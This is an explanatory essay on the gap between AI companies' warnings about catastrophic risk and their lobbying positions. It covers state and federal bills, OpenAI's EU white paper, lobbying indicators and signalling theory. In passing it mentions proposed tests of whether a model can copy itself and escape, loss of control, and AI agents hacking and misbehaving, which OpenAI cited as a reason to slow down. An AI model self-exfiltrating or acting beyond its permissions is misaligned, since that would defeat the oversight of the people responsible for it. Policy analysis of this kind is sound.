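# Why AI companies' policy positions differ from their stated beliefs about catastrophic risk

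## The question, the companies and the kinds of rule at issue

The leaders of several AI companies describe the systems they build as a possible cause of human extinction. Some of those companies have also opposed or worked to weaken laws meant to reduce that danger. The belief-policy gap is the difference between the rules that a company's stated view of the risk would seem to justify and the rules it seeks or resists. People who follow AI law disagree about why the gap exists and how wide it is. The question changed again in 2026, when the head of Anthropic asked for binding limits and the head of OpenAI, who had proposed government licensing in 2023, returned to asking for limits.

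The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic put their belief about catastrophic risk on record by signing a one-sentence statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on May 30, 2023 (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so a signatory who later opposes a particular bill hasn't broken a promise, though their opposition still needs explaining.

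Resistance followed within about a year. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, noted that he said little about AI safety, which he had raised dozens of times when he testified to Congress two years earlier. Goldman also pointed out that the hearing was about competition with China. That probably accounts for some of the difference.

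### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the argument concerns these six:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which Altman runs.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) under Dario Amodei.
- Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs.
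- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the maker of Grok.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement.
- Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI with an AI division of its own under Mustafa Suleyman.

### Kinds of rule

A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach, whereas a voluntary commitment has no such penalty. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the accord that the leading laboratories signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 as a voluntary promise to police themselves. Binding rules come in several types, or instruments, and a company can sincerely want one and oppose another.

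Disclosure rules are the lightest kind. The developer must publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk and must report serious incidents, but it can still release what it likes. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mainly disclosure laws. The FRONTIER Act, the federal AI safety bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, also builds on disclosure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day.

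One kind of rule would require AI models to be tested before release. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, from Biometric Update, describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make the largest developers submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before releasing them. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed compulsory third-party tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

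The FRONTIER Act falls between disclosure rules and a strict testing regime. Developers can release a model without first passing a test, but an official can intervene. The largest companies it covers (those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending) must hire a licensed outside verifier to assess them continuously. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. If the developer contests an order, the Secretary must justify it.

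Licensing goes further, because the developer needs permission to operate and can lose it. Altman proposed this to the Senate in May 2023. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him as wanting a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. The FRONTIER Act also includes licensing, but the government licenses the verifiers rather than the developers.

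Under liability rules, a developer pays for harm after its model causes it, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the developer careful beforehand. Liability is attractive because no regulator has to understand the model in advance. But no company could pay for the very largest harms, and after extinction there would be nobody to sue.

Pace limits restrict how fast capability grows. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included a speed limit on using AI to build better AI among his principles for legislation. VandeHei and Allen report that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic's wait is unilateral restraint, a limit one company accepts while its rivals remain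 free, whereas the proposed wait would be a universal rule that binds every competitor at once.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for a different sort of limit, on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limit would move as safeguards improved. In a commentary on the paper, Downes (2026) read the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. A movable limit still constrains the developer if somebody else decides when to raise it, so much depends on who that is.

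### State law, federal law and preemption

In the United States, both Congress and the states can make such rules. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject at all. Both are called preemption. Preemption matters a great deal to the companies because they sell the same models nationwide, and one large state can in practice set the rules for the whole country.

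The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of statute the act targets. The act would leave in place generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, and the states' own purchasing rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by the same two sponsors that would have overridden state laws for three years.

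Because a federal law can preempt state laws, a company's statement that it supports federal regulation is nearly uninformative without the text of the bill. The company could say the same thing about a bill that replaces disclosure duties in three states with testing duties in all fifty, which would raise the standard, or about one that removes the state duties and puts little in their place, which would lower it.

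### Chronology

The early requests were for strong rules. Besides licensing, Altman's testimony of May 16, 2023 proposed internal and external testing before release and publication of the results, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Six days later Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems and restrict their deployment. They also raised the possibility of a yearly cap on capability growth, so the pace limits of 2026 are not a new idea. But their proposal, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), exempted models below a significant capability threshold, and they judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies. That exemption complicates the charge that Altman reversed himself in 2025, because his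 earlier proposal was for systems that did not yet exist.

The resistance of 2024 and 2025 varied by company. According to Amodei, Anthropic helped pass the disclosure laws in California and New York, though it held that the risks were still too ill-defined for stricter rules. Congress imposed no rules in those years. Soon after returning to office, President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI oversight.

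Amodei proposed compulsory testing in June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act came in July. On September 12, Amodei called for slower improvement across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. Two days later, Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). The voluntary accord followed at the end of the month, and on November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their requests in more detail. No new law had resulted by December 2. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which could change the prospects for legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

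### The support condition

It is tempting to reason that anyone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe must favour almost any safety law. Several people close to the industry do give numbers of that size. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects some of them: over 10% for extinction within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Amodei. These figures describe the danger as a whole. Whether a rule is worth having depends on how much of the danger it would remove:

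(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss the actor counts) > (cost of the rule to the actor)

This is the support condition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a similar standard, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The Act's standard is used to judge a model on behalf of the public, while the support condition is used to judge a rule on behalf of a single voter, executive or company.

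Two people can agree on the chance and size of a catastrophe and still disagree about a bill to prevent it, without either being insincere or irrational. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance at 10% and the loss at $10 trillion, and both expect a bill requiring outside tests before release to cost $20 billion. For both of them, the bill breaks even if it lowers the chance by 0.2 percentage points. Ana thinks the main danger is companies releasing models they have not examined properly, and she expects the tests to lower the chance to 9%. That reduction is worth $100 billion, five times the cost, so she supports the bill. Ben thinks the danger comes mostly from developers abroad and from models that companies use internally before release. He expects the tests to lower the chance only to 9.99%, a reduction worth $1 billion, so he opposes the bill.

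Carla agrees with Ana about everything except whose losses to count. She runs a company worth $1 trillion and counts only what its shareholders could lose. To her, reducing the risk by the same percentage point is worth $10 billion, half of what the bill would cost, so she opposes the bill even though she expects it to remove a tenth of the risk.

The example's figure of $10 trillion is far too low for extinction. At $10 million a life, eight billion lives come to $80,000 trillion, and Ben's hundredth of a percentage point is worth $8 trillion, four hundred times the cost of the bill. So a person who counts the loss in full can't oppose a bill just because it would help only slightly. He has to think that it would do practically nothing, that it would make matters worse, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful developer, or that its true cost is enormous too. He might think the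 last of these if, like Amodei, he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, because a delay would then also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

Most of the main explanations for the belief-policy gap change some part of the condition, and several change the same part.

| Explanation | Part of the condition it changes |
|---|---|
| The warnings are insincere | The starting probability: the speaker privately thinks there is little risk to remove |
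| The rule hurts rivals more than its author | The cost, which may even become a gain |
| The rule binds too few companies | The fall in probability, because others carry on; the cost also rises for whoever is bound |
| It is the wrong instrument | The fall in probability |
| It is the wrong time | The fall in probability, which would be larger once the danger is better understood |
| The company would bear little of the loss | The loss counted |
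| Those in power dislike the rule | The cost, which now includes their displeasure |
| Self-interest has biased the estimate | Any of the three, without the speaker noticing |
| Different people hold the belief and choose the position | None: the person who decides is applying the condition with other numbers |

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, applied the explanation about rivals to Amodei's November plan. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to serve the industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. He complained that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and small developers cannot. That could be true even if Amodei is right about the danger.

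Several of these reasons can apply at once, and outsiders see only the position a company takes, not the estimates behind it. Changes in position over time are more informative. If a company asks for stricter rules just after its own tests find something alarming, it has plausibly raised its estimate of the risk. If its position changes without new evidence of danger, the more likely reason is a change in what the rule would cost the company or in who makes the decision.

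## How large the gap is and how it can be measured

The gap between AI companies' stated beliefs about catastrophic risk and their policy positions has no agreed unit of measurement. To gauge it, people have to collect a company's statements about danger and its positions on particular laws, work out which rules the statements would justify, and compare those rules with the positions. The choices made at each step can change the result.

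### From statements to a comparison

Measuring a company's stated beliefs mainly requires choosing whose statements to count. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has collected what the leaders of each company say about extreme risk. Hassabis has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said around the time of the 2025 Paris AI summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". A researcher who treats Hassabis's statement as Google's belief will therefore find a gap, but will find hardly any if they use Pichai's instead.

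Policy positions also need to be compared with beliefs stated at about the same time. In 2023 Altman's worst case was "lights out for all of us", but by 2025 he was writing that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". Comparing a 2025 lobbying letter with the 2023 statement instead of the 2025 one would count a change of mind as hypocrisy.

Positions on laws are harder to collect than they look. Companies send letters to legislators and register their views, but bills change before they pass. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 and later told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but said it wasn't certain. The Future of Life Institute records this as cautious support, though "neutral" would be about as fair. Laws also change after they pass. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, describes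 how New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's law. Opposing the 2025 text is therefore not the same as opposing the current law.

Working out what a belief implies takes the most judgement. As the support condition shows, believing the danger is high doesn't commit someone to a particular bill. One way to reduce the guesswork is to compare a company's position with what it previously asked for. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he would require independent audits of powerful models. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute lists third-party evaluations among the provisions OpenAI objected to. This comparison still leaves room for dispute, because OpenAI says it wants such rules from the federal government, not from fifty states.

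Counting the bills a company supports and opposes is a poor way to measure the gap, because bills differ in how much they burden the company. A disclosure law burdens a large developer very little, so a company that sees a serious danger needs to expect only a small benefit to favour it. Opposition to such a law is therefore stronger evidence of a gap than opposition to licensing, and outsiders can't infer much from support for it about how seriously the company takes its own warnings.

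### OpenAI's Senate testimony and its European white paper

The best-known example of the gap is the difference between what OpenAI said about regulation in public and in private. On May 16, 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency. Five weeks later, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had privately asked European officials to lighten the EU's draft AI Act. The report drew on documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The draft's heaviest duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, applied to "high-risk" AI.

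Altman called for stronger regulation in his oral testimony to the U.S. Senate than in his written testimony. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he wanted independent audits as well as the agency, and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. In the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability, and registration can be much less demanding than licensing.

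Altman also wanted licensing only for more capable future models. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for something so vast, he replied that it was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it in place as developers approached artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to name a threshold, he improvised two, the ability to help create novel biological agents and the ability to persuade or manipulate people. A regulator who read the second broadly could have applied it to models already on sale.

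The lobbying paper is older than the pairing suggests. OpenAI sent its seven-page white paper to officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing. The company made four requests:

- **Misuse of general-purpose systems.** The draft exempted a provider from the high-risk duties if it forbade high-risk uses in its instructions, but withdrew the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons" to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI argued that this would reward companies for not looking. It proposed to exempt providers that forbade high-risk uses, assessed misuse periodically and took reasonable measures against it.
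- **Text that passes for human.** A proposal in the European Parliament would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text for a person's. OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on the Act's separate duties to disclose AI-generated content.
- **Safety updates.** A substantial change to a system would have required a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI asked for an exception for changes that reduce risk. If such a change later proved harmful, the provider would have to reverse it and get a new assessment before trying again.
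- **Schools and jobs.** OpenAI wanted these high-risk categories to cover systems that make decisions about people, so that using GPT-3 to draft a job advertisement or an exam question would not count.

OpenAI told TIME that it wrote the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to give an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft Act at the time. The company said that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It didn't dispute the paper's contents or address the contrast with Altman's public appeals.

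Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the paper for TIME as "trust us to self-regulate". That describes the first request fairly, since OpenAI would have been the first judge of whether its own precautions were reasonable. It is less fair to the others, such as the exception for safety updates, which would probably have made products safer.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of OpenAI's lobbying, "They got what they asked for." The Parliament's text of June 2023 indeed didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of large "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, and OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category. But OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing. Open Future's *US government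 AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reported that the US government also told the EU in October 2022 that risk-management duties on all general-purpose providers would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the Parliament's negotiators had already struck general-purpose systems from the high-risk list by April 26, 2023. This change therefore came before Altman spoke to the Senate.

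The white paper and the testimony contradict each other less than is commonly thought. The white paper concerns GPT-3 and harms such as deception and unfair hiring, whereas the testimony recommends licences for much more powerful systems. The white paper contains no objection to rules aimed at catastrophe, so someone could honestly hold both positions.

Altman's own behaviour in May 2023 is more awkward for the company. In the same month that he testified in Washington in favour of an agency with the power to shut OpenAI down, he told reporters in London that the company could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it. He soon took the warning back, but when he made it, the Parliament's negotiators had already removed the provision that OpenAI most feared, so he was threatening to leave over what remained.

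### The compilations

Single cases can be cherry-picked, and two compilations try to cover the field more broadly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a lobbying indicator, a grid of seven companies' positions on the EU AI Act, US state laws and federal preemption. The institute drew its short summaries from press reports, company letters and trade-group letters. For nine of the 21 cells, mostly those for the two Chinese companies and xAI, it reported only that it had found no public information. Google, Meta and OpenAI resisted rules in all three areas. Anthropic opposed preemption and came to favor SB 1047, which Musk also supported.

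The grid can be no more accurate than the reporting behind it. Its entry on OpenAI and the AI Act cites TIME's story but dates the lobbying to 2023 and refers to GPT-4, although the white paper is from 2022 and is about GPT-3. The error is small, but it exaggerates the contradiction by making the white paper seem to coincide with Altman's testimony.

A later edition added SB 53, the California disclosure law. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on the bill, but the same entry quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged Newsom to align California with federal and global frameworks instead of adding state requirements. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says that Altman opposed California's efforts to regulate AI and that OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had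 worked on SB 53, for all his documents about the bill. Whether OpenAI counts as silent or opposed therefore depends on whether the coder requires an explicit statement of opposition.

An independent researcher published the other compilation in September 2025. It covers state bills, preemption, the AI Act and the companies' political spending, with links to letters and registered positions. The researcher classes OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53 and concludes that every US frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree, that they split over weak regulation, and that only Anthropic among them resisted preemption. The compilation is one person's reading of public material, and the researcher is openly opinionated, calling OpenAI's letter on SB 53 deceitful. The two compilations rank the companies in a similar order, which gives some support to the ranking, but less than it would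 if they didn't share many of the same letters and news stories as sources.

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information sharing category. Seven outside experts grade the category as a whole, and each decides how to weight the indicators, so no company gets a separate grade for policy engagement. OpenAI's B- in information sharing also reflects factors such as how openly it publishes the instructions it gives its models.

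The institute's overall finding is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and it advises the first two to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. This gap differs somewhat from the belief-policy gap because the rhetoric is reassuring. Leaders say they have safety under control, while their commercial conduct and stance on legislation suggest otherwise. A company could close this gap by behaving better without ever having warned of extinction. The cut-off date also excludes the FRONTIER Act and the September 2026 requests for slower progress.

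The institute that scores the companies also advocates its own positions on AI policy, so it isn't neutral. Its president, Max Tegmark, told reporters that US companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards", according to The American Bazaar, and the institute sends AI policy recommendations to the US government. Under one of its indicators, companies get credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven graders, founded and leads Encode, the group whose lawyer OpenAI subpoenaed. Averaging seven people's grades limits how much any one of them can tilt the result, and the underlying letters are public whoever collects them. Still, the institute's entries are a better guide to the size of the gap than its grades.

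### Quantitative studies

Statistical work has come close to measuring the gap but has not quite done so. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, used responses to the European Commission's consultation on AI rules, which ran in several rounds from February 2020 to April 2021. In 348 cases, a respondent had both rated its concerns in a questionnaire and submitted free text. They had a language model score each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, rights and explainability, and compared these scores with the respondent's own ratings on the same scale.

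The texts and questionnaire answers barely matched. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, and the highest, for rights, was 0.18. Business associations scored about one point higher on worry in their texts than in their questionnaires, the largest difference of any group.

The researchers do not conclude that businesses feign concern in public. Their model measured how prominent a concern was in a text, whereas the questionnaire asked how strong it was, so the scores could differ without any posturing. The questionnaire responses also went to the same regulator, which makes them poor evidence of private belief. The data predate ChatGPT and do not single out frontier developers. The study does, however, undermine the practice of inferring an organisation's level of worry directly from its public submissions, which is tempting for anyone measuring the gap.

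*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, which counts against the idea that industry uses comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. The study measures what commenters cite, though, not what they believe or ask for. Someone could code the same comments for the rules each company wanted and compare the results with its leaders' statements. But with about six companies and a handful of important bills, the result would be closer to a set of case histories than to a statistical finding.

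### Whether the record overstates or understates the gap

Some of the apparent gap is ordinary disagreement about the risk, and Meta is the clearest example. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called the idea of existential risk from AI "complete B.S." Mark Zuckerberg treats deception by AI systems as a theoretical, longer-term problem, though he has said that worries about bioweapons make sense. Meta's lobbying against SB 1047 was roughly consistent with its leaders' stated views, even if those views are badly mistaken.

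Google presents a milder version of the same problem, because Hassabis runs a laboratory inside a much larger company whose chief executive talks about AI quite differently. Opposing one bill also doesn't mean opposing all regulation. Musk, who has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, backed SB 1047 while most of the industry fought it, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. Counting only the bills that companies fought would make the gap look larger than it is.

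Outsiders see only part of AI companies' lobbying. OpenAI's white paper stayed private for nine months, until a journalist requested it. Critics suspect that companies are more hostile to regulation in private than in public, which is plausible because a private meeting carries less risk to a company's reputation. But the evidence is thin. The white paper is one of the few private documents that outsiders can check, and it was more moderate than the headline about it.

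Trade groups are a stronger reason to think that the record understates the gap, because they let a company oppose a bill without signing a letter itself. TechNet, which represents Google among others, opposed SB 53, arguing that its reporting duties could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. Some members may have disagreed with these letters or not paid attention to them. But Google and Meta are large enough to dissent in public, and when they don't, it seems reasonable to treat the letter as evidence of their position, though with less weight than a letter they signed themselves.

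The other reason is that AI companies and their leaders have tended to support the weakest rules. Musk's backing for SB 1047 is an exception, but the laws that Anthropic helped to pass in 2025 were disclosure laws, and it had been lukewarm about SB 1047, a stronger bill, the year before. A company that warns of millions of deaths and endorses a duty to publish its safety plans has closed only a small part of the gap between its stated beliefs and its policy positions. Anthropic has since changed its position, and in July 2026 its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told Politico that "transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore", as quoted by Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site. How far Anthropic's own draft bill goes beyond those measures is disputed.

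The gap looks widest at OpenAI. The best evidence for it is from 2024, when the company opposed a state bill containing a kind of outside check that its chief executive had asked Congress for. Anthropic's gap before 2026 was mostly in the strength of the rules it was willing to back. Meta has little gap to explain on extinction risk. xAI is hard to place because the compilations contain almost nothing on it apart from Musk's post about SB 1047.

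## Warnings that cost the speaker nothing

One explanation for the gap between AI companies' stated beliefs and their policy positions is that the leaders who warn of catastrophe don't mean it, and their companies resist safety rules because they privately see little danger to reduce. Economists have worked out fairly precisely how much outsiders can infer about such private beliefs from what people say and do.

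### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct downside for the speaker and that nobody can check or enforce. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed an expert who knows something a decision-maker doesn't, and who wants a somewhat different decision from the one the decision-maker would make if fully informed. They found that cheap talk can still carry information, but only in coarse form, and carries less as the two parties' interests move apart.

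Suppose a company knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger, and the company wants them 0.1 laxer. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the company would understate it. But it can trust the company to say "high" when the danger exceeds 0.7 and "low" otherwise. The regulator then sets the strictness at 0.85 or 0.35, the middle of each range, and the company has no reason to lie. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the company wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both. If the company instead wants rules at least 0.25 laxer, it will say "low" whatever the danger, and the regulator will ignore it.

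In this example, the regulator learns more from "high" than from "low" because "high" narrows the danger to a smaller range. "High" also goes against the company's interest. If the company gained from seeming dangerous, the regulator would learn more from "low." Much of the argument about AI warnings is therefore about whether they help or hurt the companies that give them.

A warning also proves little if insincere companies would give it too. Suppose an observer thinks a company equally likely to be sincere or insincere. A sincere company would warn with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.6. After a warning, the observer's estimate is:

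P(sincere | warning) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The warning raises the observer's estimate from 50% to only 60%, while silence would have lowered it to 20%. Repeating the warning barely changes the estimate, because a company that had a reason to give it once probably has the same reason to give it again.

Actions can do better. Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined employers who pay 2 to workers they believe to be able and 1 to everyone else. Education up to level *y* costs an able worker *y*/2 and a less able worker *y*. If employers pay the higher wage only to people above some level between 1 and 2, able workers get the education and the others don't bother. Education then reveals ability even if it teaches nothing. An act that reveals a belief in the same way is a costly signal, and it separates sincere companies from insincere ones when:

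cost to the sincere < benefit of being believed < cost to the insincere

Even an expensive action may not show that a company believes its own warnings. Suppose pausing development costs any company $2 billion in sales. A sincere company values the lower chance of catastrophe at $1.5 billion, so its net cost is $0.5 billion. If a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion, only the sincere company will pause. If the reputation is worth $3 billion, insincere companies will pause too, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Outsiders also can't tell them apart if the pause is unobservable, because an insincere company can announce one and keep working.

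### The claim that doom is marketing

Some critics think AI companies gain from their warnings. They argue that a warning advertises the product, because anything that might end the world must be powerful, and that worry about a future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. If the critics are right, the 0.6 in the example should be higher, and a warning is even weaker evidence.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes the second argument. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have a new tactic, which is to point to much larger harms that haven't happened yet. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU was negotiating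 its AI Act. Talk of losing control of AI made those problems look small and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to manage what they had built. By September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praising voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it.

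Some of his history is inaccurate. He says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the extinction statement, but they only signed it. He also complains that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium on new models observed one. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind never signed that letter, so the charge applies mainly to Musk, who was setting up xAI that same month. Talk of catastrophe also doesn't seem to have drawn attention away from present harms in the EU, whose AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept its rules on hiring and education while adding duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

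Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a version of this argument that doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. She told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people. The article also lists data centres, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking by AI agents among the subjects that companies would rather avoid. Hacking is an odd inclusion, because OpenAI cited its agents' misbehaviour when explaining why it needed to slow down in September. Her military example is more persuasive, because a law on catastrophic risk could pass in full without changing how AI is used in targeting.

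In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested the distraction argument more systematically. They split it into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: it brings in hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They asked of each effect whether it is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the growth better than talk about extinction does. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

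The researchers concluded that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allowed that some distraction may occur. Much of their evidence shows that attention to present harms held steady or grew, but it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risks. The paper is also mostly about the effects of warnings rather than the motives for them, and a company could issue warnings as publicity without distracting anyone.

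The journalist Garrison Lovely examined motives in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024. His strongest evidence is the timing of Altman's warnings. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He became more optimistic as OpenAI grew, and in September 2024 he published an essay on the coming age of AI in which the only specific downside he mentioned was disruption to jobs. If his warnings were mainly a way to sell AI, he should have given more of them once OpenAI had products.

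Lovely also compared the heads of the largest technology companies and found that only Musk had stated plainly that AI could cause human extinction. If fear of extinction were good for business, the others should have been spreading it too. Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. According to a book by Cade Metz that Lovely cites, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 partly to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

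The chronology is good evidence that Altman believed in the danger in 2015, but weaker evidence that he still does in 2026, since he could have stopped believing in it and kept using the same language. The comparison with other technology companies is less convincing. A company whose only product is the most capable model might profit from a reputation for frightening power, even if Nvidia, which sells chips, and Amazon, which sells many things, would not.

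Both replies also assume that warnings make regulation more likely. Swoboda and colleagues call deliberate distraction a risky strategy for this reason, and Lovely thinks fear of regulation may be the main pressure on executives to sound optimistic. But a warning carries this risk only if the government is likely to act on it. When Altman and Amodei asked for limits in September 2026, President Trump was calling the talk of danger a "HOAX", so they had little reason to expect strict rules soon. The same requests will be riskier in January, when Democrats take control of Congress and might grant them.

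The timing of the 2026 warnings is also consistent with either self-interest or sincere concern. As the critics point out, the warnings grew louder shortly before the midterm elections and the companies' planned share offerings. But they also followed a summer of incidents with AI agents, which would have alarmed a sincere executive. The danger could be real even if the warnings are self-serving. The digital rights group Fight for the Future argues in its *Statement* (2026) that nobody should trust the companies' leaders, but that lawmakers should believe the technology is dangerous and get advice on rules from someone else.

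### The pauses and delays of 2026

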